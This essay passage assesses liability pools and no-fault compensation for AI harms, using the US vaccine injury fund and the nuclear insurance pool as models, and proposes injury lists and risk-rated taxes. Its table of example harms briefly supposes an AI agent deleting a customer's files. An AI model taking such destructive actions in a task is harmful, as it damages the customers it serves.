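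If the precaution cost $100 million a year, the developer would pay for it under ordinary liability but not as a member of the pool. The six companies together would still gain from it, so they would want to make the developer take it. If it cost $200 million, the group would also decide against it, although it would reduce the expected harm to society by $500 million. Policing by other members can therefore replace only part of the caution that a liability limit removes. If the companies shared only the damages that the developer could not pay, the developer would keep its incentive to be careful, since it could still lose everything it had.

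The nuclear industry polices itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. Trout cites a case in which a company ignored the institute's warnings, and the institute forced out its chief executive and chief operating officer by going to the company's board and the NRC. The institute has power partly because plant owners must join it to belong to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that provides the on-site insurance the NRC requires.

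The shared premium is probably not the main reason for this. Congress created the pool in 1975, but the industry didn't found the institute until 1979, after Three Mile Island. The premium was then only $5 million per reactor, too little to justify much inspection. Trout also credits peer pressure, the fear that one accident would turn the public against every plant, and the constant threat of stricter regulation.

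AI developers have a similar reputation to protect, but they would find it harder to inspect each other. Most power companies had their own territories when the institute began, so they could share what they knew without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. They also risk antitrust claims if they agree on safety limits, and established companies could use strict rules to keep newcomers out. An independent inspector could protect trade secrets, but it would need a way to punish a developer that ignored it. In the nuclear industry, that power depends on the NRC, which won't let an owner operate without the required insurance. The nearest equivalent for AI is New York's ban on unregistered large developers, but registration there doesn't require insurance.

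## The US vaccine injury fund as a model for compensation by tax

Unlike the nuclear pool, which would collect most of its money after an accident, the US vaccine injury fund collects money in advance through a tax on each dose. It pays injured people whether or not the maker was careless. Congress created the programme in 1986 because lawsuits were driving companies out of the vaccine business.

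### Lawsuits and the price of a dose

In the early 1980s, parents sued the makers of DTP, a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough), saying that the pertussis part had caused brain damage. Later research found little support for most of these claims, but the companies still had to fight or settle them. By December 1984 the vaccine was running short. The trade newsletter Pink Sheet reported that Connaught was supplying only its existing contracts because it had no insurance, and that Wyeth was selling its vaccine at cost to Lederle, the only maker still selling it normally.

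A dose cost about 12 cents in 1980, according to Medtech Insight. By the end of 1984 Lederle charged $2.80, although its own cost was 20 cents. Its president told Congress that liability made up 30% to 40% of sales, or roughly $1 a dose. The later prices in the table come from the company's testimony in November 1990, which Pink Sheet also reported.

| Year | Lederle's price | Federal tax | Buyer pays |
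|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | $2.80 | none | $2.80 |
| 1986 | $11.40 | none | $11.40 |
| 1990 | $5.41 | $4.56 | $9.97 |

Lederle's chief executive, Ron Saldarini, attributed every price cut to the new programme and the fall in lawsuits, from 255 in 1986 to 50 in 1989. He had a reason to praise the programme, because he wanted it to continue, but Connaught gave the same explanation for cutting its price by 59%. Merck, which said it had never added a charge for liability to its measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, raised the vaccine's price from $15.15 to $24.11. Prices therefore fell where lawsuits had been a large cost. Buyers of DTP saved only $1.43 a dose, because the tax offset most of Lederle's price cut.

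*Changing Rules in Tort Law and the Market for Childhood Vaccines* (Manning, 1994) estimated the cost of liability from vaccine prices rather than manufacturers' claims. It compared the price of DTP with that of DT, a similar vaccine that leaves out the pertussis part and attracted few lawsuits, and treated the gap that opened between the two as the cost of liability. Later writers usually quote the estimate as more than 90% of the price of DTP. Some of the gap may instead be extra profit, since the companies that stayed in the market had fewer rivals. Even so, the study is unusually direct evidence that buyers can end up paying for lawsuits.

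Manning (1996), in *Is the Insurance Aspect of Producer Liability Valued by Consumers?*, treats the right to sue as insurance that buyers must purchase with the vaccine. If parents had valued that insurance at its cost, the higher price would not have deterred them. Manning estimates that by 1985 about 1 million fewer children were properly immunised against polio and the three DTP diseases because of the change in liability.

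### How a claim works

Anyone who wants more than $1,000 from a vaccine maker must now seek compensation from the fund first. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) describes the steps. The injured person files a petition in a federal court against the health secretary, not the maker. Government medical staff review the records, and Justice Department lawyers present the government's position. A special master, a court officer who acts much like a judge, then decides the claim.

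The easiest way to win is to match an official list, the Vaccine Injury Table. For each of 16 types of vaccine, it gives the injuries that the law links to it and how soon the first symptom must appear. If a claim matches, the law presumes that the vaccine caused the injury unless the government proves another cause. For any other injury, the claimant must show a medical theory, a logical chain of cause and effect, and plausible timing. Neither route requires proof that the vaccine was defective, which a claimant would need even under strict liability.

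The fund pays for medical care and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering and $250,000 for a death. Congress set both $250,000 amounts in the 1980s and has never raised them, although $250,000 then is worth roughly $700,000 in today's money. Bereaved families therefore bear more of the loss each year. The fund also pays the claimant's lawyer, usually even if the claim fails. A claimant who is offered an award can sue the vaccine's maker only by rejecting it, and the law limits the grounds for suing.

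By August 1, 2026, claimants had filed about 30,100 petitions, of which the programme had compensated 13,310 and dismissed 13,360, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the health agency that helps run the programme. Recent claimants have done better. Pearlman's *Report from the Department of Justice* (2025) puts the share compensated at about 85% between June 2024 and November 2025, partly because shoulder injuries from badly placed injections were added to the list in 2017. About 60% of awards are settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury.

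Claimants have received $5.02 billion and their lawyers $650 million. The lawyers' share has grown, reaching about 45 cents for each dollar that went to claimants in the 2025 fiscal year, not counting the government's spending on its own staff. That is still less than half of Polinsky and Shavell's estimate for ordinary lawsuits.

A decision on a petition takes two to three years on average, although Congress asked for one within 240 days. The law allows only eight special masters, and more than 3,400 petitions were waiting in September 2025. After 240 days a claimant may withdraw and sue, so delays make the fund less able to replace lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) describes a lawyer who filed and withdrew about 320 cases, many apparently so that claimants could sue Merck over its vaccine Gardasil.

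### Who pays the vaccine tax

Manufacturers legally owe the tax, which is 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents. A flu shot is taxed at 75 cents and a dose of MMR (measles, mumps and rubella) at $2.25. In a price list from CDC (2003), the US public health agency, an MMR dose cost public programmes $15.99 and private buyers $34.73, including the tax. The tax therefore made up 14% of the public price and about 6% of the private price.

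Buyers probably bear most of the tax, because schools require many of these vaccines and patients seldom pay the bill, so a small price rise is unlikely to put many buyers off. There seems to be no direct measurement of this, and, as with Google's surcharges, including the tax in the price doesn't prove that buyers bear it. Government agencies bought about half of all DTP vaccine in the 1980s, Pink Sheet reported, and a federal programme now buys vaccines for about half of American children. Most private health plans must cover recommended vaccines without charging the patient, so their share of the tax ends up in premiums. Families therefore pay the vaccine tax mostly as taxpayers and policyholders.

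The tax has raised more than the fund needed. On November 30, 2025, the fund held $4.70 billion, enough for almost 23 years of awards and lawyers' fees at the 2025 rate (Rizek, *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*, 2025). In the 2025 fiscal year it earned $169 million in interest and $131 million from the tax (KFF, *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs*, 2026). The US Treasury pays the interest, so general taxpayers now supply more of the fund's income than vaccine buyers do, in return for the use of money that earlier buyers paid in.

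### The pandemic fund

People injured by COVID-19 vaccines must use another scheme, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program. Congress created it in 2005 for products used in a declared health emergency. It has no tax of its own and depends on money that Congress appropriates to the health department, so taxpayers fund it.

The CICP has paid very few people. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) shows that by June 1, 2026, the program had received 14,760 claims and decided 8,004. It had found 149 eligible, under 2% of those decided, and paid 90. Earlier in the year, KFF counted 81 payments totaling a little over $13 million. Sixty of them were for less than $10,000, and three made up about three-quarters of the money.

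The lack of a tax is only part of the explanation. Health department staff decide these claims without a hearing, and claimants can't appeal to a court. The scheme doesn't pay for lawyers, has no list of presumed injuries for COVID-19 vaccines, and requires stronger evidence. But money also matters. During the pandemic Congress allowed the department to put emergency funds into the scheme without requiring it to. The manufacturers have almost complete immunity from lawsuits and the fund rejects most claims, so for most claimants the result is close to that of the Illinois shield bill.

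### Which AI harms would fit a list?

No government appears to have set up a no-fault fund for AI, but researchers have proposed several. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) discusses such funds for harm done by AI agents, along with lawsuits and legal immunity in return for audits and disclosure. *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran, 2025) proposes a state-backed fund modelled on the vaccine programme for people hurt in "regulatory sandboxes", where companies test products under supervision with temporary exemptions from some laws. *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation* (Sie) proposes the same model for patients injured by medical AI, who may have no claim if their doctor did nothing wrong. Brookings' *Navigating the future* proposes a victims' fund for self-driving vehicles.

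The vaccine list works because medical records show who received which dose and when, and because many of the listed injuries appear within a known time after the dose. A severe allergic reaction, for example, begins within minutes or a few hours. Some AI harms can be traced in a similar way.

| Harm | Common enough for a list? | Could a claims officer recognise it? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent deletes a customer's files | Probably | Yes, if the agent's log survives |
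| A self-driving car hits someone | Yes, as use grows | Yes, from the car's own data |
| A criminal uses a cloned voice for fraud | Yes | Sometimes, but rarely which company's software made it |
| A medical AI misses a disease | Probably | Partly, since the patient might have worsened anyway |
| A user dies by suicide after long chatbot use | Fortunately rare | No, because there are many possible causes |

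A fund would improve on liability most in cases of voice fraud. A victim who can't identify the software used has nobody to sue, but could still claim from a fund to which every company contributes. The fund would need to guard against false claims, and against banks that stop checking payments because someone else will refund the customer. A fund would be a poor fit for suicides linked to chatbots. If suicide were on a list of injuries presumed to be caused by chatbots, the fund would pay for many deaths they did not cause. If the fund required proof in each case, claimants would have to prove causation, as they would in a lawsuit.

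A list also doesn't help with a disaster that has never happened. A fund as large as the vaccine fund would cover less than 5% of the $100 billion disaster in the nuclear example. If money runs short, *Title 26, §9510* of the Internal Revenue Code requires the vaccine fund to pay claims in full in the order they are decided, so early claimants would be paid in full and later ones would wait. A disaster on that scale would need a pool that collects more money afterwards.

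### What to tax, and who decides

A tax on each dose suits vaccines because every dose of a given vaccine carries much the same risk. The risk from tokens varies more, since a token in a poem can do far less damage than one in a command to a company's payment system. Taxing each self-driving car, or each subscription to an agent that can act on a customer's accounts, would follow the risk more closely. The vaccine fund can't pay for injuries from a vaccine that Congress hasn't taxed, and under the same rule, people harmed by a free open model would get nothing from the fund. Without that rule, customers of paid models would cover harm done by free ones. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* adds that AI harms cross borders more easily than national compensation laws do.

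Compensating injuries through a tax could cost less than through lawsuits. In the earlier chatbot example, injuries of $2 million each cost $20 per subscriber per year. If claimants' lawyers cost as much per dollar of compensation as they did at the vaccine fund in 2025, the tax would need to be about $29 per subscriber. Lawsuits would cost $40 per subscriber under Polinsky and Shavell's estimate. The tax could be lower still, because a $2 million claim should need less legal work per dollar than the fund's 2025 claims, which averaged about $138,000.

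Whoever decides compensation claims for AI accidents will need evidence held by the developer. Vaccine claimants can get their own medical records, but an AI agent's logs are usually stored on a company's servers. A fund could require companies to keep these logs and hand them over as a condition of protection from lawsuits.

Control of the list of covered injuries can matter more than any single decision. The health secretary can change the list after consulting an advisory commission and the public. As secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has argued for adding conditions such as autism, although there is no credible evidence that vaccines cause it and special masters rejected the claim years ago. Big Cities Health Coalition's *Letter to ACCV on VICP* (2025), from a group of local health departments and others, cites federal estimates that up to 48,000 children could qualify at once. Divided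 among them, the fund's whole balance would come to about $98,000 each. An official who controlled a list of AI harms could drain its fund in the same way by adding widely believed but unproven harms, or could protect the industry by leaving proven ones off.

### Would companies still be careful?

A flat tax costs a careful company as much as a careless one. If such a tax replaced liability, the company in the hospital-attack example would save nothing by halving the risk, just as under the Illinois shield.

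The vaccine tax used to follow risk more closely. Pink Sheet's *Vaccine compensation* lists the first rates as $4.56 for DTP but only 6 cents for DT, presumably because of the expected cost of pertussis claims. In 1997 Congress replaced them with the flat 75 cents per disease. The table combines today's rates with HRSA's figures for claims filed and doses distributed from 2006 to 2024.

| Vaccine | Tax per dose | Compensated claims per million doses | Tax per compensated claim |
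|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | $0.75 | 3.1 | about $250,000 |
| MMR | $2.25 | 1.2 | about $2 million |
| Five-disease childhood vaccine (DTP, hepatitis B, polio) | $3.75 | 0.5 | about $6.8 million |

Flu claims are often for shoulder injuries, which cost less to compensate than most others, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. Buyers of childhood vaccines are probably subsidising claims over adult flu shots.

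Even the old rates depended on the type of vaccine and not on each maker's injury record. A tax could depend on that record, as the premiums that American employers pay for workplace injuries often do. Suppose two chatbot companies each have 10 million subscribers, and one injures 50 people a year while the other injures 150. A flat tax would charge both $20 a subscriber, while a tax based on their records would charge the first $10 and the second $30. The second company's shareholders would pay much of the $20 difference, because the company would lose subscribers to its rival if it raised its price to cover it. They would therefore have a reason to demand better safeguards.

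Accident records are a reliable guide to risk only when accidents are frequent. One $2 million injury at a start-up with 10,000 subscribers would imply a tax of $200 per subscriber, even if the company had just been unlucky. For rare disasters there is no record, so Trout would base fees on experts' estimates instead.

Defenders of the vaccine programme reply that regulators already make companies careful. Philipson, Sun and Goldman argue that if the Food and Drug Administration demands more safety than lawsuits would produce, liability only adds to the price. They found that the programme lowered vaccine prices without making vaccines less safe. *Is de-litigation associated with a change in product safety?* (2013) tests the same question, and its later published version linked vaccines licensed after the change to more reported side effects. Such reports are weak evidence, because almost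 anyone can file one and they don't show that the vaccine was the cause.

The history of individual vaccines supports the fund's defenders. In the 1990s American doctors moved to a pertussis vaccine with fewer side effects, after the programme had removed most of the threat of lawsuits. In 1999 the reporting system that Congress had created alongside the fund picked up cases of a dangerous bowel blockage after a new rotavirus vaccine, and the maker withdrew the vaccine within months.

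AI has no equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, so if a flat tax replaced lawsuits, developers would face less pressure to make AI safe, with no comparable regulator to make up for it. The tax would do less harm if people could still sue a developer that had been reckless or had hidden a known fault. A public fund would also leave a record of injuries, unlike the confidential settlements in the chatbot suicide cases.
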